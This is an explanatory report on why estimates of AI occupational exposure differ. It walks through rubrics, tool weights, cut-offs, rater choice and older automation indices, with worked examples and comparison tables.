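# Why estimates of AI occupational exposure disagree

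## What an exposure estimate is, and how far apart the estimates lie

Occupational exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which AI could affect the tasks in an occupation. Economists, international bodies and AI companies estimate it to find out which workers AI is likely to affect, ideally before any effect appears in employment statistics. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) lists the OECD, the International Monetary Fund, the World Economic Forum and the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) among the bodies that rely on these estimates.

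A high exposure score does not forecast job loss. Rossana Merola and colleagues, in the ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), point out that the scores don't account for wages or whether automation would be profitable. The scores also leave out demand. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that the occupation grows.

Estimates of the share of a country's workers who are exposed to AI range from almost none to more than half, depending on who made the estimate and how. Much of that spread comes from steps in the calculation that rarely appear in headlines, and has little to do with different views of AI.

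### From tasks to a count of workers

Nearly all current estimates treat an occupation as a list of tasks. David Autor and colleagues formalised this view in 2003 to explain how computers had replaced people in routine tasks and helped them in analytical and interpersonal ones, often within the same job. The same reasoning applies to AI. The AI company Anthropic, quoted by HR Dive, gives the example that AI can grade a teacher's homework but cannot manage the classroom, so a single rating for teachers would hide the difference between these tasks.

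AI can automate a task, which means doing it in place of the worker, or augment it, which means helping the worker do it. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* divides a nurse's work into tasks that AI leaves unchanged, augments, automates or creates. Exposure scores are usually much cruder. Under the most common scoring rule, a task counts as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes, whether through automation or augmentation. Definitions of exposure also differ. Merola and colleagues describe exposure indicators as estimates of how far AI can substitute for people, while Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, asked how much of a job AI could "meaningfully augment". Neither kind of score includes new tasks, because the raters start from a list of what people already do.

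That list is usually O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Release 31.0 holds 18,838 task statements, along with ratings of their importance, relevance and frequency. Mouchel and colleagues used a slightly older release and had 923 occupations to score, with about twenty tasks each.

Counting workers requires another list, the *Standard Occupational Classification* (SOC), which US federal agencies use to classify them. Its 2018 edition has 867 detailed occupations, grouped into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups. O\*NET splits some SOC occupations more finely, so an analyst has to combine the O\*NET scores within each SOC code before attaching employment figures. Outside the United States, the scores match jobs less closely. Few countries keep task data this detailed, and the ILO brief warns that people with the same job title can do quite different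 work in different economies. Henseke and colleagues avoided the problem by using British workers' own reports of which tasks matter in their jobs.

With the lists in place, the calculation has three steps. A rater, who may be a person or a language model, applies a written rule (the rubric) to each task. Under the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, whose 2023 ratings remain the standard benchmark, a task scores 1 if a general AI system alone could halve the time it takes at equal quality. This is direct exposure. A task that would meet the rubric only with further software, integration or image handling has tool-dependent exposure and earns partial credit. That credit is the tool weight, δ, which Eloundou and colleagues set at one half. All other tasks score 0. The analyst then averages the task scores, for example by the share of working time each task takes up:

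occupation score = Σ (share of working time × task score)

Last, the analyst picks a cut-off, often 0.5, and adds up everyone who works in an occupation above it.

A hypothetical office job held by 200,000 people shows how much these steps can change an estimate even when the job and the technology stay the same. The workers spend 40% of their time drafting letters, and a chatbot alone could halve that time. They spend another 30% updating records in the employer's database, which a chatbot could speed up only if it were connected to that database. They spend the remaining 30% receiving visitors, where AI saves them no time. The occupation score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55, so all 200,000 count as exposed. If the tool weight is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the score falls to 0.475 and none of them count. If the tool weight stays at 0.5 but the three tasks are weighted equally, the score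 is exactly 0.5, which is not above the threshold, so again none of them count.

A score of 0.55 does not mean that AI will automate 55% of the job, let alone that 55% of the people in it will lose their jobs.

### Four quantities under one name

News reports use "exposed to AI" and similar phrases to mean at least four things: what AI could do, what people use it for on a particular platform, who says they use it, and what has happened to jobs.

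Estimates of what AI could do are judgements, and their main attraction is that researchers can make them before any firm has adopted the technology. The rated indices of Mouchel and colleagues and of Henseke and colleagues are of this kind, as is the ILO's 2025 global index. According to Aix-Marseille University, researchers built the ILO index by combining survey answers with rounds of expert discussion to score the tasks in the international classification of occupations. Equitable Growth, a US research organisation, writes in *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* that exposure scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture." That seems fair for ratings of capability, but less so for scores built on records of use, which do measure use, though not capability.

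Such records come from a single company's product. Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations and automated requests to its Claude models by O\*NET task and reports which tasks appear. A task may be missing because AI cannot do it or because the people who do it use another product. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of legal professionals who rely on specialised services. Recorded use does not prove exposure either. Of 1,288 tasks that counted as in use on Claude, 159 were rated as not exposed even in the version of Mouchel and colleagues' index that does not use Claude data. People can use AI for a small part of a task without halving the time the whole task takes. Capability is therefore not simply an upper limit on actual use.

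Surveys measure the adoption rate, which is the share of workers or firms that report using AI in a stated period. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) survey employed adults in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The US Census Bureau asks businesses a similar question every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* relays recent results. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares surveys of workers and businesses with one of senior executives. In all of these surveys, a yes answer doesn't show which tasks the respondent has in mind or how much time AI saves.

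Other studies examine whether AI has already changed employment. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports US firms' answers to a Census Bureau question about how AI had changed their headcount. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Both surveys rely on managers' own judgment of what AI caused. Comparing employment in more and less exposed occupations avoids this, but Equitable Growth notes that it is hard to separate AI's effects from those of other economic changes in the same years.

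### The figures side by side

| Figure | Question asked | Unit | Cut-off | Country | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.7% (36.2 million) | Could a language model, alone or with added software, halve the task's time? | Workers, by occupation | Occupation score above 0.5 | US | 2023 ratings | Mouchel and colleagues |
| Under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the rater | Could generative AI cut the task's time by a quarter? | Jobs | Job score above 0.5 | Britain | Worker surveys of 2017 and 2023–24 | Henseke and colleagues |
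| One in four | How far could generative AI take on the occupation's tasks? | Jobs | Exposed "to some degree" | World | 2025 | EUI, on the ILO index |
| About 49% | Has Claude performed the task? | Occupations | At least a quarter of tasks | Claude users, any country | January 2025 to February 2026 | Anthropic |
| 45.2% | Do you use generative AI for your job? | Employed adults aged 18–64 | Any use | US | Second quarter of 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
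| 24.6% | Did this business use AI in any of its functions? | Firms | Any use in the past two weeks | US | 21 September to 4 October 2026 | Kent Applied, on Census data |
| About 78% | Has your firm adopted AI? | Workers, by employer | Any adoption by the firm | US | November 2025 | Allen |
| 2.3% more staff, 2.0% fewer, 95.7% no change | How did AI affect total employment? | Firms | Any change in the past six months | US | November 2025 to February 2026 | Tabarrok, on Census data |

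### Where two estimates can part

Any two of these figures can part at six points, and most pairs part at several of them at once.

- Definition: what counts as exposure, or as use. On the 2023 ratings, Mouchel and colleagues find 5.5 million US workers above the 0.5 cut-off if only direct exposure counts, and 74.1 million if tool-dependent exposure counts in full. Survey wording has similar power. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions", and measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18% of firms. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", a change that Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces to an executive order.

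- Rater: who, or which model, applies the rubric. The British range in the table comes from nine language models that rated the same tasks under the same rubric. They agreed far better on which jobs rank higher than on how high the scores should be.

- Population observed: whose work, or whose answers, the data contain. Claude's users are not a cross-section of the workforce, a problem known as platform selection. Surveys have a milder version of it, since a worker, a senior executive and whoever fills in the Census form do not see the same things. In late 2025 about one in ten respondents to the Census question answered that they did not know whether their firm used AI.

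- Weighting: how much each task, worker or firm counts. Eloundou and colleagues weight tasks by whether they are core or supplemental to the occupation, Anthropic has Claude estimate the time each one takes, and Mouchel and colleagues use time shares derived from O\*NET's frequency ratings. For firms the choice is starker. In the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the same survey yields an adoption rate of 18% if every firm counts equally and 32% if firms count in proportion to their staff. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms, by Allen's figures, but they employ 56% of the workers.

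- Cut-off: where a matter of degree becomes a yes or a no. Eloundou and colleagues require AI to halve a task's time, whereas Henseke and colleagues are content with a quarter off. A survey can count any use or only daily use, which in Allen's data for November 2025 is the difference between 41% and 12% of US workers. The cut-off on the occupation score can even reverse a comparison. The version of Mouchel and colleagues' index that leaves out Claude data has a lower average score across occupations than the 2023 ratings (0.297 against 0.345), yet it places more workers above 0.5 (39.0 million against 36.2 million).

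- Date: when each ingredient was fresh. Researchers still apply ratings from 2023 to employment data from 2026, although the systems those ratings describe are long out of date. Adoption moves within months: the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, well below the autumn figure in the table. Pooled records have a quirk of their own. Anthropic found that Claude had handled at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of jobs when it used data from January 2025 alone, and in 49% once it combined its reports. A tally of every task that has ever appeared can rise as new data come in, but it cannot fall.

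## Indices built from expert judgement, abilities and patents

Some scores still in use are much older than the 2023 ratings. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers followed earlier indices by Frey and Osborne, by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, and by Felten, Raj and Seamans when it built its own measure in *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the think tank EIG, still used the Felten index to list the most and least exposed occupations. Those three indices, and a fourth that Michael Webb built from patents, predate ChatGPT.

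### Seventy labels and a classifier

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) asked how susceptible 702 US occupations were to "computerisation", meaning automation by any computer-controlled equipment. They had in mind mobile robots and machine learning on large datasets, with Google's driverless cars as a leading example.

Frey and Osborne started with 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt most sure about. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled each one 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data, and 0 if it could not.

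To reach the other 632, they picked nine O\*NET variables that stood for obstacles to automation. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces captured the difficulty of perceiving and handling objects. Originality and fine arts captured creativity, while social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others captured social intelligence. They then trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that can fit curved and interacting relationships, to predict the labels from the nine variables. For each occupation the model estimates a number *f*, which can take any value, and a standard formula turns it into a probability:

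P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an *f* of 4 gives about 0.98.

A high score in Frey and Osborne's index means that the whole occupation is probably automatable, which is a much stronger claim than saying AI could speed up half its tasks. Telemarketers, title examiners, hand sewers and insurance underwriters share the highest score, 0.99. Frey and Osborne set a threshold of 0.7 and found 47% of US employment, or about 65 million jobs, above it. They thought these jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", but did not estimate how many would be.

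Frey and Osborne tested their classifier by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, a hundred times over. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the test compares the classifier with the researchers' own labels, it shows only that they labelled consistently, and the labels could still be wrong. The classifier's final scores also contradict some of the labels, which Frey and Osborne intended because they treated the labels as noisy. They had labelled waiters and waitresses as not automatable, yet the final automation score for that occupation is 0.94. The occupations of model and sports umpire both score 0.98. A likely reason is that all nine variables measure obstacles to automation, so an occupation that demands little on them gets a high score whether or not any machine can do the work.

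In 2013, Frey and Osborne described social interaction as an obstacle to automation, writing that computers struggled with it even when it took place purely in text. That assessment is now dated, because people routinely use chatbots for this kind of interaction.

### Rating activities and abilities

*What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) covers machine learning as it then existed, especially deep neural networks that learn to map inputs to outputs, and excludes robots. Its rubric has 23 statements about a piece of work, and raters mark their agreement with each from 1 to 5. One criterion is whether the actions and results can be measured well enough for a machine to learn the link between them.

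Crowd workers rated 2,069 work activities that different occupations share, rather than every occupation's task list. Ten workers rated each activity, according to the project slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. The researchers then assigned these ratings to the matching tasks and averaged the tasks within each occupation. A high score means that much of the work suits machine learning. Concierges and mechanical drafters have the highest score, 3.90, just ahead of morticians, and massage therapists have the lowest, 2.78.

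Plasterers are also in the bottom five, although Frey and Osborne give them a 0.84 probability of automation. The results differ at least partly because the studies considered different technologies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted extensive physical activity as a difficulty for machine learning, whereas Frey and Osborne expected builders to move work into factories, where robots could do it.

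Averaging task scores within each occupation narrows their range. Individual tasks score from 2.38 to 4.48, but the middle half of occupations lies between 3.40 and 3.50. A change of a few hundredths of a point can therefore move an occupation past a large part of the workforce in the ranking, and crowd workers' ratings seem unlikely to be that precise.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, skipped tasks altogether. They took ten AI applications in which researchers had recorded progress, such as image recognition, translation, reading comprehension and strategy games, and 52 human abilities from O\*NET, from written comprehension to stamina. Crowd workers judged whether each application was related to each ability. Adding up the answers across the ten applications gives every ability an AI score, and an occupation's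 score is the average over its abilities, weighted by how important each one is to the job and how much of it the job requires:

occupation score = Σ (ability's AI score × importance × level) / Σ (importance × level)

Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries are at the top of this index, and dancers are at the bottom. A high score means that the occupation relies on abilities related to AI applications, whether AI would replace those abilities or assist them. The ten applications are weighted equally, so playing video games counts as much as translating. The scores are standardised, so they rank occupations against one another but do not show where exposure begins. Anyone using them to estimate the percentage of workers exposed must choose a cut-off separately.

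### Matching the wording of patents to the wording of tasks

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) wanted to avoid using raters. He started with 16,485 patents whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "neural network", "deep learning" or "reinforcement learning". A program then extracted pairs of verbs and their objects from the titles alone. For example, "Method for diagnosing diseases" yields *diagnose, disease*. This produced 8,264 pairs, about one for every two patents.

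The same program extracted pairs from O\*NET's task descriptions. Webb grouped the nouns into broader categories, so that a patent about mammals could match a task about animals, and scored each pair in a task by the share of all patent pairs that resembled it. If pairs like *diagnose, condition* make up 0.1% of the patent pairs, the pair scores 0.001. The occupation's score is the average over all its pairs, with more weight on the tasks that matter most to the job.

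A high score means that inventors have been patenting AI for tasks like those the occupation involves. Power plant operators, chemical engineers, logistics managers and credit analysts score high. Baristas, chief executives and university professors score low. Astronomers also score high, but Webb thinks AI is more likely to be a tool for them than a replacement.

Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* welcomed the method for cutting through subjective claims. The method does remove the raters, but its scores still depend on wording, as Webb's own check on lawyers shows. He compared his scores with a manual study by Dana Remus and Frank Levy, and they agreed on 95.4% of the matched working hours. But the comparison left out document review, the only category of legal work on which Remus and Levy expected AI to have a strong impact. The pair *review, document*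 scored zero even though AI patents for that work existed, because their titles used the phrase "providing electronic discovery" and the program could not connect the two phrases.

Later researchers have also used patents. RAND (2023), a US research organisation, found that up to 15% of workers were in occupations highly exposed to AI patents in 2019.

The design of an index also affects whether low-paid or high-paid occupations look more exposed. In Frey and Osborne's results, the probability of automation falls steeply as wages rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost no relationship with wages (a correlation of −0.14), while Webb's AI scores peak around the 90th percentile of wages. The model of Liu et al. (2025) is closer to Webb's results. It predicts that AI will shift demand towards lower-paid occupations with lower educational requirements, whereas earlier technologies did the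 opposite.

### One clerk in four indices

For example, Frey and Osborne give bookkeeping clerks a 0.98 probability of being automatable, ranking them 671st out of 702 occupations, where 702nd is the most automatable. The researchers never labelled bookkeeping clerks by hand. They did label accountants, file clerks and data entry keyers as automatable, and the classifier treats occupations with similar values on the nine variables alike. Their probability is high because the job requires little persuasion, originality or care for others, and none of the variables measures bookkeeping itself.

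The clerk's work scores high under the machine-learning rubric because it leaves records from which a machine can learn. Two neighbouring occupations, brokerage clerks and credit authorizers, are in the top five, both with a score of 3.78, well above the average of 3.47. However, the occupations ranked near them have changed, and they now sit just below morticians.

Felten and colleagues' formula should again give bookkeeping clerks a high exposure score, because the job relies on reading, number work and close vision and hardly at all on strength or stamina. But the same is true of actuaries, financial examiners and most other people who work at a desk. Frey and Osborne's variables for originality and negotiation had lowered the scores of many of these professionals. Clerks may rank lower in Felten and colleagues' index because so many professionals move up, even though the clerks' own work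 looks no safer.

The clerk's position looks most different in Webb's index. Webb scores software separately from AI, and "record" and "store" are the two most frequent verbs in his *software* patents, with objects such as information and data. In the AI index, the pair *maintain, record* scores zero and *analyze, data* scores 0.47%, so a clerk's score rises with any analysis on the task list but not with record-keeping. This is defensible because ordinary software could already keep records, and Webb wanted to know what AI would add. Frey and Osborne had no reason to make that distinction, because they were interested in automation by any kind of computer.

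A clerk's job can therefore be rated almost certain to be automatable in one index and unremarkable in another without either being wrong, because the two indices concern different technologies. Calling both numbers "AI exposure" obscures this difference.

### Whole occupations or individual jobs

The best-known objection to Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate is that they gave everyone in an occupation the same score. In *Revisiting the risk of automation* (2017), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey in which workers reported what they do in their jobs. When they scored whole occupations, 38% of US jobs were at high risk. When they let tasks vary between workers in the same occupation but kept the rest of the method the same, the figure dropped to 9%.

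Bookkeeping clerks were one of their examples. In an earlier paper for the OECD, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), they noted that only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The 0.98 is based on a typical clerk who does little of either, but most actual clerks do some.

Scoring workers individually instead of by occupation can change the total at high risk by a lot, mainly because the total counts only people above a cut-off. For example, in an occupation of 100,000 people, 40,000 might do only routine records work and have a 0.95 probability of automation, while 60,000 also deal with clients and have a probability of 0.60. Scoring the occupation as a whole gives an average of 0.74, which is above the cut-off of 0.7, so all 100,000 count as being at high risk. Scoring each person separately puts only 40,000 above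 the cut-off.

Scoring workers individually can also raise the count. If the average had been 0.65, scoring the occupation as a whole would have added nobody to the total, while individual scoring would have added any workers above the threshold. Individual scoring lowered the count here because many workers in supposedly automatable occupations reported tasks that are hard to automate.

Frey and Osborne conceded in 2013 that their estimates miss variation within occupations. Their approach is still partly defensible, because a worker's current tasks protect the job only if the employer keeps organising the work in the same way. Webb gives the example of a railway ticket inspector, who can be replaced by a ticket barrier even though the barrier cannot walk through the carriages. If the inspector also helps lost passengers, a survey of tasks would make the job look safer than it is. Frey and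 Osborne mention a warehouse firm that made navigation easier for robots by putting bar-code stickers on the floor. Brynjolfsson and colleagues go further and expect firms to separate the tasks that suit machine learning from those that don't and regroup them into new jobs. In that case, neither occupations nor individual jobs as they exist today are stable units to score.

Individual scoring seems clearly better for estimating how many people now hold jobs that a machine could take over entirely, and 9% is more credible than 47%. The redesign argument is a reason to think 9% could be too low, but it is a weaker defence of 47%. Although Frey and Osborne considered whether tasks could be simplified when they labelled the 70 occupations, they still gave everyone in an occupation the same score, however much the work differs between employers.

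The problem persisted when researchers began rating tasks with language models in mind. Headcounts based on the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues still put every bookkeeping clerk in the country on the same side of the cut-off.

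## The rubric behind most current figures

Those 2023 ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The team wanted a measure specifically for language models, because the older indices covered machine learning or automation in general. They rated the 19,265 tasks that O\*NET then listed by whether AI could halve the time each task took at equal quality.

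The researchers collected two sets of ratings. An early version of GPT-4 rated every task. The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models. They mostly rated O\*NET's 2,087 broader work activities, and the researchers then applied those labels to the tasks under each activity. The human raters usually did not know which occupations an activity belonged to, which is awkward because one activity can cover very different tasks. Carrying out financial transactions, for example, covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques and an online merchant emailing a confirmation.

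### Four labels and three scores

Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop, ordinary software and OpenAI's most powerful language model, but no other physical tools. The model they had in mind could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied it. "Equal quality" meant that whoever receives the work would not notice, or would not care, that a model had helped. There were four possible labels:

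- E0, no exposure: the model cannot halve the time at equal quality, or the task needs a lot of human interaction, such as an in-person demonstration.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, can halve the time. Typical cases are translating, writing code and summarising a medium-length document.
- E2, tool-dependent exposure: the model alone may not be enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on top of it that would halve the time, such as a program that searches an employer's own records.
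- E3, exposure through images: the time saving depends on a system that can also read or create images, for example to extract text from a PDF. Eloundou and colleagues merge this label with E2 in all their analyses, so it counts as tool-dependent too.

To apply the E2 label, raters have to imagine tools that could be built on a language model, whether or not those tools exist or anyone wants them. Booking a table at a restaurant, one of the rubric's worked examples, is E2 because someone could build a tool that lets people ask a language model to use existing booking software. Negotiating a contract is E2 because each side could write down its position and have a model resolve the dispute, although many people would first have to agree to work that way. Prescribing antihistamines is also E2, even though a doctor still has to make the final decision.

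The requirement that AI halve the time a task takes is also a judgement call. Eloundou and colleagues call it "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it because raters would find it easy to interpret. They also chose a fairly high threshold because they guessed that real time savings would be smaller than the raters expected.

To get from labels to an occupation's score, let *a* be the share of the occupation's work that is directly exposed and *b* the share that is tool-dependent. With δ as the tool weight,

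occupation score = a + δ × b

Eloundou and colleagues report the score at three values of δ, the weight on tool-dependent exposure. They call the score alpha when δ is 0 (only direct exposure counts), beta when δ is one half, and zeta when δ is 1 (tool-dependent exposure counts in full). They treat alpha as a lower bound and zeta as an upper bound. The half weight in beta represents the extra investment that complementary software requires, but it is a convention because they did not estimate that investment.

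The paper's headline figures use the beta score. In 2023, they put about 80% of US workers in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and about 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. These figures reflect what raters expected of the language models of that time and of software that developers might build on them at some unspecified date.

"Half of their tasks exposed" is a loose description of a beta score of 0.5. An occupation gets that score if half of its tasks are directly exposed and the rest are not exposed at all, but also if every task depends on software that nobody has built yet. In the human ratings, only 3% of workers were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed when tasks that need such software counted as unexposed, and 49% were when those tasks counted as fully exposed.

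In the 2023 ratings, exposure tends to rise with pay and education, which reverses the pattern Frey and Osborne found for wages. About a third of workers in jobs that typically require a bachelor's degree were in occupations with a beta score above 0.5, compared with none of the workers in jobs that need the least preparation.

### One occupation at three tool weights

Suppose 50,000 people work as grants officers for charities, and all of them divide their time between the same five tasks. The table shows how much each task adds to the occupation's score.

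| Task | Share of time | Label | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters to applicants | 25% | E1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Summarise short applications | 10% | E1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Check applicants against the charity's records of past grants | 30% | E2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Copy figures from scanned receipts | 15% | E3 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Visit funded projects | 20% | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
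| Occupation score | | | 0.35 | 0.575 | 0.80 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, no grants officers count as exposed when the tool weight is 0, and all 50,000 do when it is one half or 1. The switch happens where 0.35 + 0.45δ = 0.5, which is at a tool weight of one third. More generally, if *a* is below 0.5, an occupation crosses the cut-off when

δ > (0.5 − a) / b

An occupation with no direct exposure can therefore never score higher than δ. The usual beta score gives half credit, so such an occupation cannot score above 0.5 even if software could speed up every task in it. An occupation that consists mostly of tool-dependent tasks will score close to δ. If many people work in such occupations, moving δ past the cut-off will move a large number of them across it at about the same value of δ.

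This seems to be what happens with the 2023 ratings. When Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the US headcount from GPT-4's labels, using employment figures for May 2021, most of the increase from 5.5 million to 74.1 million workers came between weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Over that range, the headcount grew nearly sixfold, from 10.5 million to 61.5 million, while the average worker's exposure score less than doubled, from 0.249 to 0.454.

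At half credit, Mouchel and colleagues count 36.2 million workers, or 27.7% of those covered. The original figure was 19%, with the same tool weight and cut-off. One reason for the difference is that Eloundou and colleagues treated the human ratings as their main results, while Mouchel and colleagues used GPT-4's, which are a little higher on average (0.34 against 0.30 across occupations).

### The same tasks rated again in 2026

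Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the old figures. They also had seven open-weight language models from six developers rate all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in a recent release of O\*NET. Anyone can download and run open-weight models.

They also updated the rubric. The imagined system is now an AI agent that can browse the web, fill in forms, edit documents and spreadsheets, manage email and log in to an employer's systems through a browser with the worker's own password. It has no custom-built connection to company databases. Looking up current facts online was an example of E2 in 2023, but the imagined system can now do it on its own. E2 now covers tasks that need deeper integration, and E3 covers tasks where the time saving depends on understanding images.

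The researchers produced four versions of their index to test how two design choices affected the result. One choice was whether to give the models evidence. In the versions with evidence, each model received up to five relevant passages from a collection of about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts, along with six O\*NET facts about working conditions, such as how often the job involves face-to-face discussion. The model also had to split the task into two to five smaller steps and base its label on the steps that take up most of the worker's time. In the versions without evidence, the models received only the descriptions of the occupation and the task.

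The other choice was whether to simply average the seven ratings or to weight the models so that the combined score comes as close as possible to Anthropic's data on which tasks people use Claude for.

With half credit for tools, the four versions put these numbers of US workers above 0.5:

| | Plain average of the seven models | Fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Without evidence | 69.0 million | 49.9 million |
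| With evidence | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |

Adding evidence lowers the plain-average count by 30 million workers, almost as many as the total above the cut-off in the 2023 ratings. It is unclear which part of the evidence causes the drop, because the researchers added the passages, the facts about working conditions and the step-by-step instructions all at once. The instructions could plausibly account for much of it, since a model that has to identify what takes up the time in a task should be less likely to rate the task as exposed just because it involves some writing. Confirming this would require a test that adds the parts one by one.

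Fitting the index to Claude use lowers the count further, for a reason that has little to do with what AI can do. About 92% of the tasks have a usage score of zero in Anthropic's data. The mixture of models with the lowest scores best matches a target that is mostly zeros, so the procedure put about half of the weight on Qwen3, the most conservative of the seven models, and none on two others. Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the unfitted version for describing capability. That seems right, so 39.0 million is the more meaningful of their two figures with evidence. It might still be too low, because fairly small models rated what much larger systems can do.

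### What became of the tool-dependent tasks

The new index differs from the 2023 ratings mainly in how many tasks it rates as dependent on tools that would still have to be built. GPT-4 had put 41% of tasks in that class, while the seven newer models, when given evidence, put between 12% and 24% there. Six of the seven also rated a larger share of tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had, so their exposure ratings were not lower across the board.

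Mouchel and colleagues traced 7,641 tasks that GPT-4 had labelled E2, the tool-dependent class. In the fitted index, 41% of these drop to no exposure, 41% stay tool-dependent and 18% rise to direct exposure. Among lawyers' tasks, for example, preparing legal briefs rises to direct exposure, while presenting cases to judges and juries drops to none.

So the half credit of 2023 covered some work that AI can now speed up without additional tools, and some work for which the expected tools have not appeared or which depends on the worker being physically present. Separating the two groups requires new labels, because changing the tool weight raises or lowers the credit for both by the same amount.

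New labels also introduce mistakes. In the fitted index, the score for paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86, which is plausible, but the score for court reporters falls from 0.96 to 0.21. Mouchel and colleagues group court reporters with occupations built around real-time interaction, yet such a low score is hard to accept for a job that consists largely of turning speech into text.

The tool-dependent class has fewer tasks, so the total depends less on how much credit that class gets. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5. Both versions of the new index shown are the ones with evidence.

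| Tool weight | 2023 GPT-4 ratings | New index, plain average | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The highest count is more than thirteen times the lowest under the 2023 ratings, and three and a half times the lowest under the plain average of the newer models. That is an improvement, but two defensible ways of counting still differ by about 35 million people.

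The table also shows that it is risky to say newer methods find more or less exposure than the 2023 ratings, because the answer depends on how much weight tools get. Both versions of the new index show more exposed workers than the 2023 ratings if only direct exposure counts, and fewer if tools count in full. At the conventional weight of one half, one version shows more and the other shows fewer.

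### Whether evidence could fix the weight

Mouchel and colleagues argue that neither data nor more knowledge about AI can settle the tool weight. In their view, the weight expresses how much a time saving should count today if it requires software that does not exist yet, and that judgment depends on what the index is for.

Their own results suggest that choosing the weight that best matches actual use would not solve this problem. For the plain-average index, raising the tool weight from 0 to one half barely changes the correlation with occupation-level Claude use (0.675 to 0.662) but almost triples the headcount, from 13.9 million to 39.0 million. The best weight also depends on the index. Of the five weights they tried, one half gives the closest match to Claude use for the 2023 ratings, while 0 does for the plain-average index. Even if one weight were clearly best, it would only be the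 best match to what one company's customers do now.

Their claim goes a little too far, because even though data can't settle how much weight a hypothetical tool deserves, they can show whether the tool now exists. Suppose the grants officers' records of past grants are in an ordinary spreadsheet. A current AI agent can open it, so checking applicants against it could now count as direct exposure. The directly exposed share of the job would rise from 0.35 to 0.65, and the occupation would be above the cut-off at any tool weight. Updating the labels shrinks the part of the estimate that depends on the weight, as the comparison between 2023 and 2026 shows.

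Some cases will always remain unsettled, and for those the weight has to depend on the purpose of the estimate. A ministry planning ten years of training courses has good reason to count software that firms will probably build. Someone looking for effects of AI in last year's employment figures has good reason to leave it out, because software that did not exist cannot have eliminated any jobs. Half credit is not obviously right for either of them. Its main advantage is that it is the usual choice, which makes new figures comparable with old ones. A headcount published at only one weight, with no mention of the others, is much less informative than it appears.

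### How the ILO index scores tasks

*Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), which presents the ILO's 2025 global index, scores each task from 0 to 1 by how far generative AI could automate it, with no tool weight. A score of 1 means that AI can do the task without any human involvement, which is a stricter standard than halving the time. If AI can write a first draft that a person must check and finish, the task could get the top score under the 2023 rubric but only a middling one from the ILO.

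The team worked with NASK, a Polish national research institute, and started from Poland's classification of occupations because it lists 29,753 tasks, about ten times as many as the international classification. They sampled 2,861 of these tasks and surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland. Each respondent used a slider to rate how far generative AI could automate 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group, such as managers or clerical workers.

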